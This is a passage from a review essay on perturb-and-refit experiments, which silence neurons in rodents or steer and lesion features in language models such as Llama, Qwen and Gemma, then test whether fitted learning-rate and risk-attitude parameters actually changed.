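On average, the rational agent had a weight of 0.84 and the lottery agent 0.14. A rat with these weights takes the lottery about 14% of the time when the prize is zero, because the rational agent hardly ever chooses it then, and about 98% of the time when the prize is very large. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the rational agent to the surebet agent would lower that upper limit to 78%, however large the prize. A fall in ρ leaves both limits unchanged, but the rat needs a larger prize before it switches to the lottery. This distinction matters for one rat whose choices looked risk-neutral, because the fit explained them by a ρ of 0.64 together with a habit of choosing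 the lottery.

The refit gave a lower ρ in all four frontal experiments (drug or light, one hemisphere or both), and the drop was significant in three. The exception was muscimol in both hemispheres, which had the largest effect on choices but the least data. There the fit could not distinguish a much lower ρ from a much stronger habit of choosing the surebet. To find the indifference points, Bao and colleagues had to extend a fitted curve to a wider range of lottery values, which suggests that some silenced rats preferred the surebet even to the best lottery. If so, their choices did not reach the curve's upper limit, which would have separated the two explanations.

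The perturbation was not perfectly specific either. In both experiments that silenced a single hemisphere, the weight of the surebet agent rose significantly along with the fall in ρ. Bao and colleagues simulated changes in either ρ or the weights, and their fitting procedure recovered these changes accurately. But they did not simulate changes in both together, and the fits suggest that silencing sometimes changed both.

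The model also leaves out probability weighting, and indifference points for single-prize lotteries can't distinguish its effect from that of curvature in the utility function. Suppose the surebet is 5 microlitres and the chance of winning is 50%. A rat with ρ = 0.76 is indifferent when the prize is 12.4 microlitres, and a rat with ρ = 0.6 is indifferent when the prize is 15.9. A rat that keeps ρ at 0.76 but treats the 50% chance as 42% is also indifferent at 15.9. The experiment is good evidence that silencing lowered the value of the lottery relative to the surebet, but the claim that it did so by changing the curvature of the utility function depends much more on the model.

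Bao and colleagues' explanation fits the weaker reading. They simulated a network of six randomly connected nodes whose combined activity represented the lottery's value. One node represented the frontal area. Silencing it cut the average response to the largest lottery from 45 to 22 spikes per second, while the value of the surebet, which they assumed was stored elsewhere, stayed the same. No node stored the utility exponent ρ, but the value fitted to the network's activity fell from about 0.76 to 0.6 after the silencing. Many, but not all, of the random networks they tried behaved similarly.

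Bao and colleagues found that silencing the parietal cortex shifted no parameter reliably over whole sessions. They then looked at the beginning of each session and found more surebet choices, which corresponded in the model to a change in habit and not in ρ. They advise caution about this result because they had searched for a definition of "early" that made it significant.

A null result can also mean that the drug did not work, so the experimenters added trials on which both ports gave the same reward. Silencing one side of the parietal cortex strongly biased these free choices toward that side, while choices between the lottery and the surebet in the same sessions showed no significant bias. This positive control used twice the dose of the main experiment, so it shows that the method can affect the area but not that the smaller dose was sufficient. It also does not show how large a change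 in ρ the main experiment could have missed.

By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the lateral orbital area while mice chose between juices. The relative value of the juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. The area clearly matters for the task, but these effects look more like a breakdown of valuation than a change in one parameter.

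### Reward sensitivity in the mouse prefrontal cortex

In another mouse experiment, *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, Nishio, Kondo and colleagues (2024) attributed a change in risky behaviour to reward sensitivity. They trained five mice to pull a lever for water. Each pull had a 90% chance of triggering an unpleasant puff of air near the eye after one tone, and a 10% chance after another. Seven other mice did a version without air puffs, in which the chance of getting no water was 90% after one tone and 10% after the other. Each mouse later had one session after an injection of muscimol into the medial prefrontal cortex and one after an injection of a neutral fluid.

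Muscimol made the mice pull more often after the tone that signalled a likely air puff, but did not change how often they pulled in the version of the task without air puffs. The puffs disturbed the lever movement as much as before, so the mice still felt them.

For the air-puff task, the behavioural model updates the value of pulling by

Q_pull ← Q_pull + α(κ_r·r − κ_p·p − Q_pull)

where r is 1 if water arrives and p is 1 if a puff does. The parameter κ_r is the sensitivity to reward and κ_p the aversion to the puff. A third parameter, ψ, is the value of leaving the lever alone, and the model also has a forgetting rate. Nishio and colleagues kept the values fitted during training and changed one parameter at a time to match the muscimol session. Raising κ_r gave the best match in all five mice. After the neutral injection, the best parameter varied from mouse to mouse and improved the match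 only slightly.

However, lower aversion predicts nearly the same behaviour. Once learning has settled, and ignoring forgetting, the log-odds of pulling are κ_r − 0.9κ_p − ψ after the high-risk tone and κ_r − 0.1κ_p − ψ after the low-risk tone. The table uses invented starting values of κ_r = 3, κ_p = 4 and ψ = 0.5.

| Change | Pulls after high-risk tone | Pulls after low-risk tone |
|---|---|---|
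| None | 25% | 89% |
| Raise κ_r to 5.5 | 80% | 99% |
| Lower κ_p to 1.2 | 80% | 92% |
| Lower ψ to 0 | 35% | 93% |

Higher reward sensitivity and lower aversion predict the same behaviour on the high-risk tone, where the behaviour changed. Their predictions differ only on the low-risk tone, where the mouse already pulls on most trials and has little room to change. In this example, ψ fails mainly because the model doesn't allow it to be negative. The search would also miss a mixture of higher reward sensitivity and lower aversion, as would any refit that frees one parameter at a time. Nishio and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may have changed.

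The procedure might have favoured κ_r because the mice pulled more from the first trials of the muscimol session, before the model could learn new values. The researchers therefore repeated the search with starting values that already reflected the changed parameter, and it again chose κ_r in every mouse. This removes one source of bias but does not show how often the search would choose κ_r if κ_p had changed. Running the search on simulated mice with a lower κ_p would measure this directly.

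The version of the task without air puffs provides some further evidence against a general urge to pull. An urge large enough to raise the pull rate from 25% to 80% in the air-puff task should also have raised pulling after the tone that meant water was unlikely, but pulling after that tone did not increase. This result doesn't show that reward sensitivity, κ_r, stayed the same. Water followed only 10% of pulls after that tone, so raising κ_r by 2.5 would add only 0.25 to the log-odds of pulling and move a rate of 25% to 30%. The result also doesn't rule out a fall in κ_p, which would have no effect without air puffs.

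The experiment supports the conclusion that silencing this area reduced the weight of punishment relative to reward, a ratio similar to loss aversion λ. To attribute the change to κ_r, the experimenters would need to vary reward size and puff strength separately, keep the pull rates away from 0 and 100%, and fit both parameters together.

### Many cells at once

Each of these experiments perturbed a whole population of neurons. Light that acts only on serotonin or dopamine neurons is more selective than a drug that spreads through tissue, but it still affects many cells at once. Bao and colleagues suspect that some muscimol reached the neighbouring motor cortex, because four of their rats also responded more slowly.

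Neurons within a target area can also differ. Of the 1,690 neurons that Bao and colleagues recorded in the frontal orienting field, about 7% tracked only the lottery's value, 24% only the upcoming choice and 18% both. Silencing the area removes all of these signals. The lower ρ might come from losing the value-only neurons and the stronger surebet habit from losing the choice-only neurons, or both effects might come from losing the same neurons. Refitting the behavioural model can't distinguish these possibilities, because both involve the same perturbation and the same choices.

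A change in the target parameter also doesn't show how many of the silenced or stimulated cells were responsible. The result could look the same whether 100 gates jointly set α, as in the earlier hand-built network, or one gate set it alone and the other 99 had no effect. Null results are also ambiguous, because if some parietal neurons raise ρ and others lower it by the same amount, silencing both groups at once leaves ρ unchanged.

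These experiments can show that a population of neurons affects a fitted parameter. They come closest to singling out one parameter when the rival models predict different behaviour on the choices the animals actually faced. To find out which cells matter, experimenters would have to silence smaller and smaller groups in the same animal, but its behaviour changes with practice, thirst and fatigue. An artificial neural network with frozen weights can start every test from the same state, so an experimenter can perturb each unit separately and then in combinations.

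## Experiments on learning in artificial networks

Most experiments that damage a trained agent measure only how well it performs afterwards. Meyes and colleagues, for example, compared rewards before and after zeroing units. A lower reward can mean that the agent learns more slowly, chooses less consistently or can no longer control the pole. Some experiments on language models have come closer to the perturb-and-refit test. One refitted a behavioural model after the perturbation, but its parameters described exploration and did not include a learning rate.

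### A prediction-error feature in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Meta's language model Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per episode, each between Left and Right. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and earned no points. The second earned points and ended the episode. Each route always earned the same number of points, and the prompt listed the earlier episodes. The group ran 100 games of 30 episodes and picked the moves at random in the first seven episodes of each game, so that the prompt would include a range of outcomes. After that, the 70B model scored well above chance and often found the best route. The 8B version stayed near chance.

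The behavioural model was Q-learning, which extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule to tasks with several steps. It stores a value Q for each action a in each situation s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, a prediction error that also includes the best value available in the next situation s′. The discount γ sets how much that future value matters. With γ = 0, the model ignores future value and reduces to Rescorla–Wagner.

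Demircan and colleagues compared models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices Llama made. Q-learning scored 2729, the myopic model 2864, and a model that only repeats past choices 5745, which is worse than chance. The difference between the first two was significant across games (p = 0.001) but small. The myopic model learns nothing about the first choice, which is never rewarded directly, and treats the second choice just as Q-learning does. If the two models share their other settings and start from zero, the whole gap of 135 comes from the first choices. Q-learning would gain that much by giving each of Llama's 2,300 first choices a probability of 53% instead of 50%.

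The group then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of Llama's 80 blocks, or layers. The feature that best tracked the temporal-difference error was in block 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variance. The correlation may be slightly inflated, because the group chose to average the error over the last four moves partly for how well that setting matched the activations.

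Setting this feature to zero before each choice significantly lowered Llama's rewards and made its choices less like those of the Q-learning model. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Both conditions used the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error alone can't explain the difference. The control is weaker if the low-correlation feature was also less active. When the group multiplied the prediction-error feature by −10, features in later blocks tracked values and errors less closely.

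The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects how Llama plays the game, but it did not test whether the feature controls α. Demircan and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.99 in the behavioural model, and they report no new estimate of α after the lesion.

### Why a worse fit is not a lower learning rate

Suppose the behavioural model gives option A a probability of 80%, and the intact network picks A 80% of the time. The average negative log-likelihood is 0.50 per choice. After a lesion, the network picks A only 60% of the time, and the negative log-likelihood under the old parameters rises to 0.78. Refitting lowers the predicted probability to 60% and the negative log-likelihood to 0.67. It stays above 0.50 because choices closer to 50/50 are harder to predict, even for a model that is exactly right.

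Either a lower α or a lower β could produce the 60%. The lesion might also have changed γ or replaced Q-learning with another strategy. All of these changes make the fit worse if the parameters are kept at their old values, but they have different effects in the two-step game.

| Effect of the lesion | Fit after refitting | Pattern in the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lower α | As good as on simulated choices | Both choices improve more slowly |
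| Lower β | As good as on simulated choices | Both choices stay more random, even late in the game |
| Lower γ | As good as on simulated choices | Only the first choice becomes more random |
| Different strategy | Worse than on simulated choices | Depends on the strategy |

The extra analysis fits the intact, lesioned and control games jointly, with separate values of α, β and γ for each condition. It should also include a tendency to repeat choices, an extension Demircan and colleagues suggest for their model. The existing games might be enough for this, but a recovery study would have to confirm it. Because the payoffs never change, α affects only how fast the values approach them. Once the values have settled, further choices provide almost no information about α, and the seven random episodes take up part of the informative period. Games in which the payoffs change midway would be more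 useful, and the group already used such games to train the autoencoders.

Even a clear drop in the fitted learning rate, α, would not show that the feature controls it, because the feature might instead carry part of the error signal. If the feature supplies 40% of that signal, zeroing it shrinks every update by 40%, and the fitted α falls from 0.1 to 0.06. Coddington and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with dopamine, and perturbing the feature only after disappointing outcomes could resolve it.

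The autoencoder's features can't be negative, so a feature that is zero after disappointments carries only the positive errors. Zeroing it would lower α⁺ and leave α⁻ unchanged, which would also make Llama look more risk-averse in a game with uncertain payoffs.

The timing of the lesion also affects whether the experiment can isolate learning. The serotonin experiment stimulated neurons after the mouse had chosen, so the effect on later choices suggested a change in learning. Demircan and colleagues changed the activations just before each choice, when a lesion could disrupt how Llama uses values it has already worked out. An experimenter could instead zero the feature only while Llama processes the outcomes of earlier episodes, and leave it intact when Llama chooses.

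Another of the group's tasks would be better for refitting a learning rate. They simulated 50 Q-learning agents navigating a 5 × 5 grid, gave Llama the records and had it predict each next move. Zeroing four features that correlated with the agents' errors at 0.75 or more made the predictions significantly worse, while control lesions had very little effect. The published comparison covers only how well Llama predicted the moves. But the intact and lesioned models receive the same history, and the agents' learning rate, α, is known to be 0.1. Experimenters could add agents with α = 0.3 and 0.5, fit a learning rate to Llama's predicted probabilities, and check whether the fitted rate tracks the agents' α before and after the lesion.

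A third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk on a hidden network and predicted the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Zeroing an error-like feature in block 64 cut the accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Such features may therefore help Llama predict sequences in general, which is another reason to check for off-target effects. The group found similar correlations in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither played the two-step game as well as Llama, and the lesion results come only from Llama.

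### Exploration, value and switching

Three other studies have perturbed language models in ways that bear on learning or choice, but none estimated a learning rate. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) zeroed features related to exploration. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) zeroed neurons that predict success. *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) steered models toward or away from changing the subject.

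| Study | Outcome measured | Behavioural model refitted? | Closest parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | Reward and fit to Q-learning | No | α, β or γ |
| Pan and colleagues | Discoveries and exploration weights | Yes, without α | Weights on uncertainty and empowerment |
| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy on test questions | No | None; the neurons track a value |
| Leckie and colleagues | Rate of switching category | No | Tendency to repeat or switch |

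Pan and colleagues used *Little Alchemy 2*, a video game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The behavioural model was a regression that used an element's uncertainty and empowerment to predict whether a player would pick it. Uncertainty is high for elements the player has rarely used, and empowerment is high for elements likely to lead to many further discoveries. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. The fitted weights describe two kinds of exploration, and neither weight is equivalent to α or β.

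In Llama 3.1 70B, a feature in layer 2 correlated with uncertainty at 0.73, and one in layer 72 correlated with empowerment at 0.55. Zeroing the empowerment feature lowered the fitted weight on empowerment. Pan and colleagues conclude that the feature can control the use of empowerment as a strategy. That seems too strong, because most of the language models they tested already had empowerment weights near zero, so the weights could not fall much. When they strengthened the feature, even the best setting they tried only brought performance close to its original level. Zeroing an equally active feature as a control would show whether the drop was specific to the empowerment feature.

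With the uncertainty feature zeroed, Llama mostly named elements it didn't have, which left too few valid moves for a refit. The feature is so early in the network that it may carry basic information about the game's history that any strategy requires. The results were different in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where zeroing the empowerment feature changed little, while zeroing the uncertainty feature greatly reduced the weight on uncertainty and clearly hurt performance.

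In the same study, Pan and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Raising it directly makes choices less consistent, but in the regression it appeared as a larger weight on uncertainty. This is probably because the models kept repeating old combinations at low temperatures, while random picks spread over the whole inventory and included more of the rarely used elements. A lesion that only added noise could produce the same result, and the refit would then wrongly indicate that the lesioned feature controls uncertainty-seeking. Adding a separate term for randomness to the behavioural model would reduce this risk.

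Xu and colleagues trained a small probe network to predict, from one layer's activations, whether a language model's answer would be correct. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons. Borrowing terms from neuroscience, they call these "value neurons" and use "dopamine neurons" for those that track how much each paragraph of the model's reasoning raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer.

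A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an accuracy of 75.2% on mathematics problems. Zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer cut this to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Accuracy was 74.6% after zeroing random neurons and 65.8% in a stricter control, which zeroed neurons chosen by a standard measure of importance called Wanda. Zeroing value neurons in one of the four layers also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 percentage points. On two tests of factual recall, one score rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 3.

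Xu and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the neurons may be specific to reward, but call the evidence preliminary. They note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The length of the answers could also contribute to the contrast. A lesion that causes an error in 1% of steps would hardly affect one-step answers, but only 37% of 100-step solutions would be free of errors.

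The experiment doesn't include a series of rewarded choices, so α and β can't be fitted. The neurons are proposed to represent V, which makes them poor candidates for α. If value neurons also represent the options in a bandit, zeroing them should shrink the difference between the options and lower β. This could be tested with the same neurons on a different task.

The steering experiment by Leckie and colleagues has no rewards either. The researchers asked language models to name as many animals as they could. People and language models both tend to name animals in clusters, such as several farm animals followed by several sea animals. The researchers counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. They trained a classifier to predict switches from the activations just before each name, and used its weights as a steering direction.

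At layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, steering one way along the switching direction raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.07. As a control, the group steered with random directions of the same size, perpendicular to the switching direction. At the most effective layers, the effect of steering differed significantly from that of the controls in all five models, although negative steering worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B.

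In log-odds, the two shifts in Gemma are almost equal in size, +1.74 and −1.69. The direction therefore acts much like a constant added to the tendency to switch, or subtracted from the tendency to repeat, which would match the choice-trace weight φ better than α. However, in the sample output with a lowered switch rate, the model keeps naming cows, goats and pigs, so some of the drop may come from forgetting the instruction to name different animals.

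If the same direction also worked in a bandit task, comparing its effects after rewarded and unrewarded choices would help identify the parameter it controls. A constant tendency to switch should raise the log-odds of switching equally after both. A higher learning rate, α, should make the network more likely to stay after a reward and more likely to switch after an unrewarded choice. The overall switch rate could rise in either case, so it can't distinguish them.

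### An experiment that would test α directly

No published study may yet have perturbed units in a recurrent or meta-learning agent and then refitted the learning rate α, though these agents are the obvious place to start. Jensen lists adaptation of the learning rate to volatility among the main results from Wang and colleagues' recurrent agent, but that result comes from fitting the intact agent's choices. Tiny recurrent networks are even easier to inspect, as are disentangled networks, which are trained with a penalty that encourages them to keep separate quantities in separate units.

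A trained agent may not have a constant learning rate. Ji-An and colleagues check for this with a phase portrait, which plots how much each outcome changes L, the log-odds of choosing A, against the current value of L. For a Rescorla–Wagner learner that still values option B at zero, a reward on A changes L by α(β − L), so the plot is a straight line with slope −α that reaches zero at L = β. For a learner that uses Bayesian inference, the plot is a curve. If this learner strongly prefers B, an unexpected reward on A changes its preference only a little, whereas a Rescorla–Wagner learner makes its largest updates after such surprises.

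Ji-An and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to collect rewards in a two-step task, and its phase portrait resembled that of Bayesian inference. The portrait of a one-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices also had curved lines, which suggests a learning rate that depends on the current preference. If an agent learns this way, a perturbation that only shifts its average preference can change the fitted learning rate α by moving the agent to a steeper or flatter part of the curve.

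The experiment could run as follows.

1. Train about 20 GRU agents with 48 units each on two-armed bandits that alternate between stable and volatile payoffs, then freeze the weights. Add a hand-built agent with a known gate as a positive control.
2. Draw the phase portrait of each intact agent and fit α separately in the stable and volatile stretches. Interpret α only in agents whose choices the behavioural model predicts about as well as its own simulated ones.
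3. Pick candidates whose activity follows α between the two kinds of stretch, and rank them by how strongly small changes in their activity affect the updates. Reserve new runs for the test.
4. Record choices and rewards from the intact agents, replay them to the intact and perturbed versions, and read the log-odds directly.
5. After 20 trials, multiply the candidate's update gate by one third, two thirds or four thirds. In other runs, swap the candidate's activity between stable and volatile stretches. Do the same to control units with similar activity.
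6. Fit α⁺, α⁻, β and φ together in every condition. Then let the perturbed agents choose freely, to check that the result also holds when they generate their own outcomes.
7. Repeat the perturbation on groups of units, up to the whole layer.

Replaying known outcomes gives precise predictions. In the table, the intact agent has α = 0.3 and β = 5 and has tried only option A. Each of three perturbations reduces the log-odds after one reward from 1.5 to 0.5.

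| Perturbation | After one reward | After two | After ten | After ten and one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.55 | 4.86 | 3.40 |
| α falls to 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.26 | 2.93 |
| β falls to 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Log-odds of repeating fall by 1 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 3.86 | 2.40 |

The three cases differ clearly after ten rewards. They also differ clearly in the ratio of the second column to the first, which is 1.9 for the lower α, 1.7 for the lower β, and 3.1 for the lower tendency to repeat. A plain Rescorla–Wagner learner that starts from zero cannot produce a ratio of 3.1.

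The swap in step 5 is the most demanding test. If one unit alone controls the learning rate, the swap should exchange the α values of the stable and volatile stretches and leave β unchanged. If no single unit has an effect but the whole layer does, the units set the learning rate jointly, unless the remaining units compensate for each lesion. If the swap moves α only partway, the unit is one of several that contribute. A unit that scales the prediction error could pass all of these tests, so the experiment also needs runs in which the perturbation is applied only after unrewarded choices.

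## Experiments on risk attitude in artificial networks

Work on risk attitude has come closer to the perturb-and-refit test than work on the learning rate has. One group steered a language model, collected new choices between gambles, and refitted ρ along with the probability weighting and a measure of loss aversion. Two other groups steered models and measured the change in choices or bets, but did not refit a utility parameter. All three experiments depend on the unsteered model having a fairly stable risk attitude, which a change of task or wording can disrupt.

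### How stable the target is

The coin-flip experiments with Claude Opus 5 showed that the layout of a question can move a certainty equivalent by several times its variation between runs. Differences between tasks can be larger. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 to gamble with in games that lose money on average. When the models chose their own bets on a slot machine, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 72% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 48%. In an investment task with three losing gambles and a safe exit, the order reversed, with Llama going bankrupt in 7% of games and Gemini in 51%. Some of this reversal may come from the order of the menu, which listed the riskiest gamble first for Llama and last for Gemini.

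The rules of a single game also affect how often a model goes bankrupt. When every stake was fixed at $70, Llama usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, although its average bet fell to $31. A risk attitude inferred from the size of single bets would wrongly rank the second condition as the more cautious one. In a separate run where Llama could also choose its stakes, Lee and colleagues told it that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, and its bankruptcy rate dropped from 82% to 47%.

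Switching a model's written reasoning on or off can change its choices just as much. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that without reasoning, models often accepted gambles at about the same rate whether the gamble was better or worse than the sure amount. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from refusing to accepting at the point where the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure amount. When the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B chose between a known 50% chance and an unknown one, it mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, which made it seem indifferent.

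An experimenter who claims that a unit controls risk attitude therefore has to specify the task, wording and reasoning mode. They should also measure how much the fitted parameters vary across equivalent wordings in the intact model.

### Emotion vectors and the refitted parameters

Tak and colleagues wanted to know whether emotions change a language model's decisions the way they change people's. They used a probe on the model's activations for emotional and neutral texts to find a direction for each emotion. They added this direction to two of Qwen3-4B's layers at every token, including those in the reasoning it wrote before each answer. For comparison, they prompted the model to pretend to feel the emotion.

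The choices were between a sure amount S and a chance p of winning G. The behavioural model was

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ) − b))

This is the earlier model of risky choice with an added bias b, a tendency to accept or refuse gambles regardless of their value. The network always gave its most probable answer, so the fitted β reflects how much its choices varied across wordings and gambles, rather than randomness from sampling.

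Without steering, ρ was close to 1 and the probability weighting was nearly linear. The fear vector lowered ρ steadily as its strength increased. The steered model still responded to payoffs, gambling more often when the gamble was better. The anger vector shifted choices the other way, toward gambling. A graded effect that runs in both directions is hard to explain as general damage to the model, although the comparisons with the unsteered and prompted models don't show what a random vector of the same size would do.

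Under the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled at any of the payoffs tested, and Qwen3-8B accepted too few gambles for a stable fit.

### Whether the fear vector changed ρ

Fear changed both the fitted probability-weighting curve and the utility parameter ρ. Tak and colleagues estimate the weights from certainty equivalents. For gambles with one prize, these determine only the ratio c/ρ, where c is the weighting parameter, so fitting either parameter requires an assumption about the other. If they assumed linear utility when fitting the weights, and weights equal to the probabilities when fitting ρ, both results could reflect the same change.

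A change in ρ alone would produce a weighting curve much like the reported one. If fear lowered ρ to 0.75 and the model still weighted probabilities accurately, a fit that assumes ρ = 1 would give a weight of 0.20 for a 30% chance, 0.62 for a 70% chance and 0.87 for a 90% chance. Tak and colleagues describe this pattern under the fear vector, with too little weight on small to moderate probabilities and closer to normal weights on large ones.

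Their first analysis describes the same choices with ρ fixed at 1 and weights assumed accurate, estimating only β and b. Fear then appears as a bias against gambling or as a weaker response to payoffs. For each of three explanations, the table shows how far a gamble's average payoff must exceed the sure amount for the model to be indifferent between them.

| Explanation | $10 sure, 30% chance | $10 sure, 70% chance | $100 sure, 30% chance | $100 sure, 70% chance |
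|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ falls to 0.9 | $1.43 | $0.40 | $14.31 | $4.04 |
| ρ stays at 1, c rises to 1.11 (a = 1) | $1.43 | $0.40 | $14.31 | $4.04 |
| ρ stays at 1, bias worth $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |

The first two rows match because c/ρ is the same in both. With the bias, by contrast, the required premium is the same at every stake. The experiment used sure amounts from $10 to $100 and chances from 30% to 70%, so the data could show whether the premium grows with the stakes. A curve that pools all the gambles by the difference in average payoff hides any such growth.

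The range of gambles also limits the fits. In the design that Tak and colleagues describe, the gamble's average payoff is always within about 15% of the sure amount. An agent that weights probabilities accurately would refuse all of these gambles once its ρ fell below about 0.7, so a lower estimate would depend on assumptions about choice noise. Similarly, if ρ = 1, the gambles can pin down the weight given to a 70% chance only if that weight lies between about 0.61 and 0.82. If a curve fitted to these gambles goes much lower, that part is an extrapolation. Measuring ρ down to 0.5 over the same probabilities would require sure amounts as low as 30% of the gamble's average payoff.

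### Loss aversion when the model refuses everything

To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin flips that won between $5 and $14 or lost between $5 and $14. They fitted the boundary at which the model accepts half of the gambles:

G = k + λL

Here L is the possible loss and k is an entry fee, the extra gain needed for the model to accept any coin flip. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's λ was about 1, so it showed little loss aversion. The fear vector raised the entry fee. Tak and colleagues consider this consistent with greater sensitivity to losses, but a general reluctance to gamble would have the same effect. If the fit left out the fee, an agent with λ = 1 and a fee of $2 would look loss-averse, because it needs a gain of $7 to risk $5 (a ratio of 1.4) and a gain of $14 to risk $12 (a ratio of 1.17).

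Comparing the two tasks could test for a general reluctance to gamble. A bias worth $1 of average payoff would add $1 to the premium in every gain-only gamble. In a coin flip, the same bias would appear as a $2 entry fee, because raising the prize by $2 raises the average payoff by only $1. If the measured entry fee were twice the measured bias, neither ρ nor λ would be needed to explain the effect of fear.

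The fear prompt made the model refuse every coin flip, so λ could not be identified. The best gamble on offer risked $5 to win $14, so any λ above 2.8 would produce the same refusals. A large entry fee or a rule never to gamble would also produce them. To plot a boundary anyway, Tak and colleagues set λ 5% above the highest ratio of gain to loss that the model had refused. When the model refuses every gamble, this gives 1.05 × 2.8 = 2.94, which depends only on the list of gambles and should not count as an estimate of λ.

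### Coherence and reasoning under steering

Before interpreting the parameters, Tak and colleagues checked whether the model's preferences were coherent enough to have a utility function. They tested four axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness: the model gives the same answer when the options swap places.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: as the odds of a gamble improve, the model switches from refusing to accepting only once.
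- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which one it prefers.

Steering modestly lowered compliance with the four axioms, and stronger steering lowered it more. An agent that changes only its ρ still satisfies all four, so the drop indicates that steering changed something other than ρ.

Probability weighting is one possible explanation. An agent with ρ = 1, a = 0.65 and c = 1 prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the reversal violates independence. Swapping the order of the options should not affect such an agent's answers, so extra failures of completeness would be a sign of damage. The steering results combine the four axioms in one score, which can't distinguish probability weighting from damage. Separate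 scores for each axiom under fear alone would be more informative, because the published averages also include anger, joy and sadness.

One published reasoning trace suggests that steering at high strengths damages the model's reasoning. When a strongly fear-steered Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, it repeatedly lost track of the question and considered whether it had to pick the worse option. It eventually answered $100 today, which a refit would count as an ordinary preference. One example can't show how common such confusion was, and this one comes from the top of the range of strengths that the group considered usable.

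The vector might make the model more cautious by changing how later layers value a gamble, or by making the model write frightened reasoning that would lead any reader to a cautious answer. An experimenter could test the second explanation by copying the steered model's reasoning into the unsteered model's context and recording the answer. If the unsteered model became just as cautious, the text would be enough to explain the shift.

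The results also varied between model families. In Olmo3-7B, prompting sometimes separated the fitted utility curves more cleanly than the vectors did. The fear vector's effect on probability weighting differed between models. Findings about ρ in Qwen3-4B may not hold for other models, even when the vectors are built the same way.

### A vector fitted to 3,000 choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction related to gambling choices rather than emotions. They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between two gambles, each with some chance of winning $100, $50 or nothing. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. How often each kind of gamble survived over 3,000 rounds shows how strongly the model preferred it.

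The researchers then asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They regressed its answers on the activations, separately at each layer, and used the coefficients as steering vectors. They built a second set from its answers about how much it would pay for the same gambles, and a third from the difference between its activations for words such as "danger" and for words such as "safety".

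The first two methods measure how attractive a gamble is, which is not the same as risk attitude. With the value of $100 set to 1, an expected-utility agent values these gambles at

p₁₀₀ + 0.5^ρ · p₅₀

where p₁₀₀ and p₅₀ are the chances of winning each prize. The only term that depends on ρ is the weight on the $50 prize, which is 0.5 at ρ = 1 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.5. A better chance of winning $100 is attractive at any ρ. The regression may therefore have found a direction for the value of a gamble, much as a search for α can find a unit that tracks V.

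The test used four choices between a gamble and a sure amount. One offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, another offered a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5, and the other two turned the same amounts into losses. Zhu and colleagues added each vector at multipliers from −900 to +900 and read the probability of each answer from the output. The vectors from the model's choices and stated prices made the model more likely to choose the risky options at positive multipliers and less likely at negative ones, while the word-based vectors had little effect.

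For each method, Zhu and colleagues averaged the difference in risky choice between +900 and −900 over the same four gambles at each layer, and kept the layer with the largest average. Of the 42 layers, the best was layer 39 for both behavioural methods and layer 41 for the word lists. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the effect. If random vectors typically shifted the average by 5 percentage points and layers were independent, the best of 42 would shift it by about 11 points. All three methods had this advantage, so selection alone doesn't easily explain why two worked and the third did not. Testing on new gambles would give a fairer estimate of the effect's size, and testing random vectors would provide the missing baseline.

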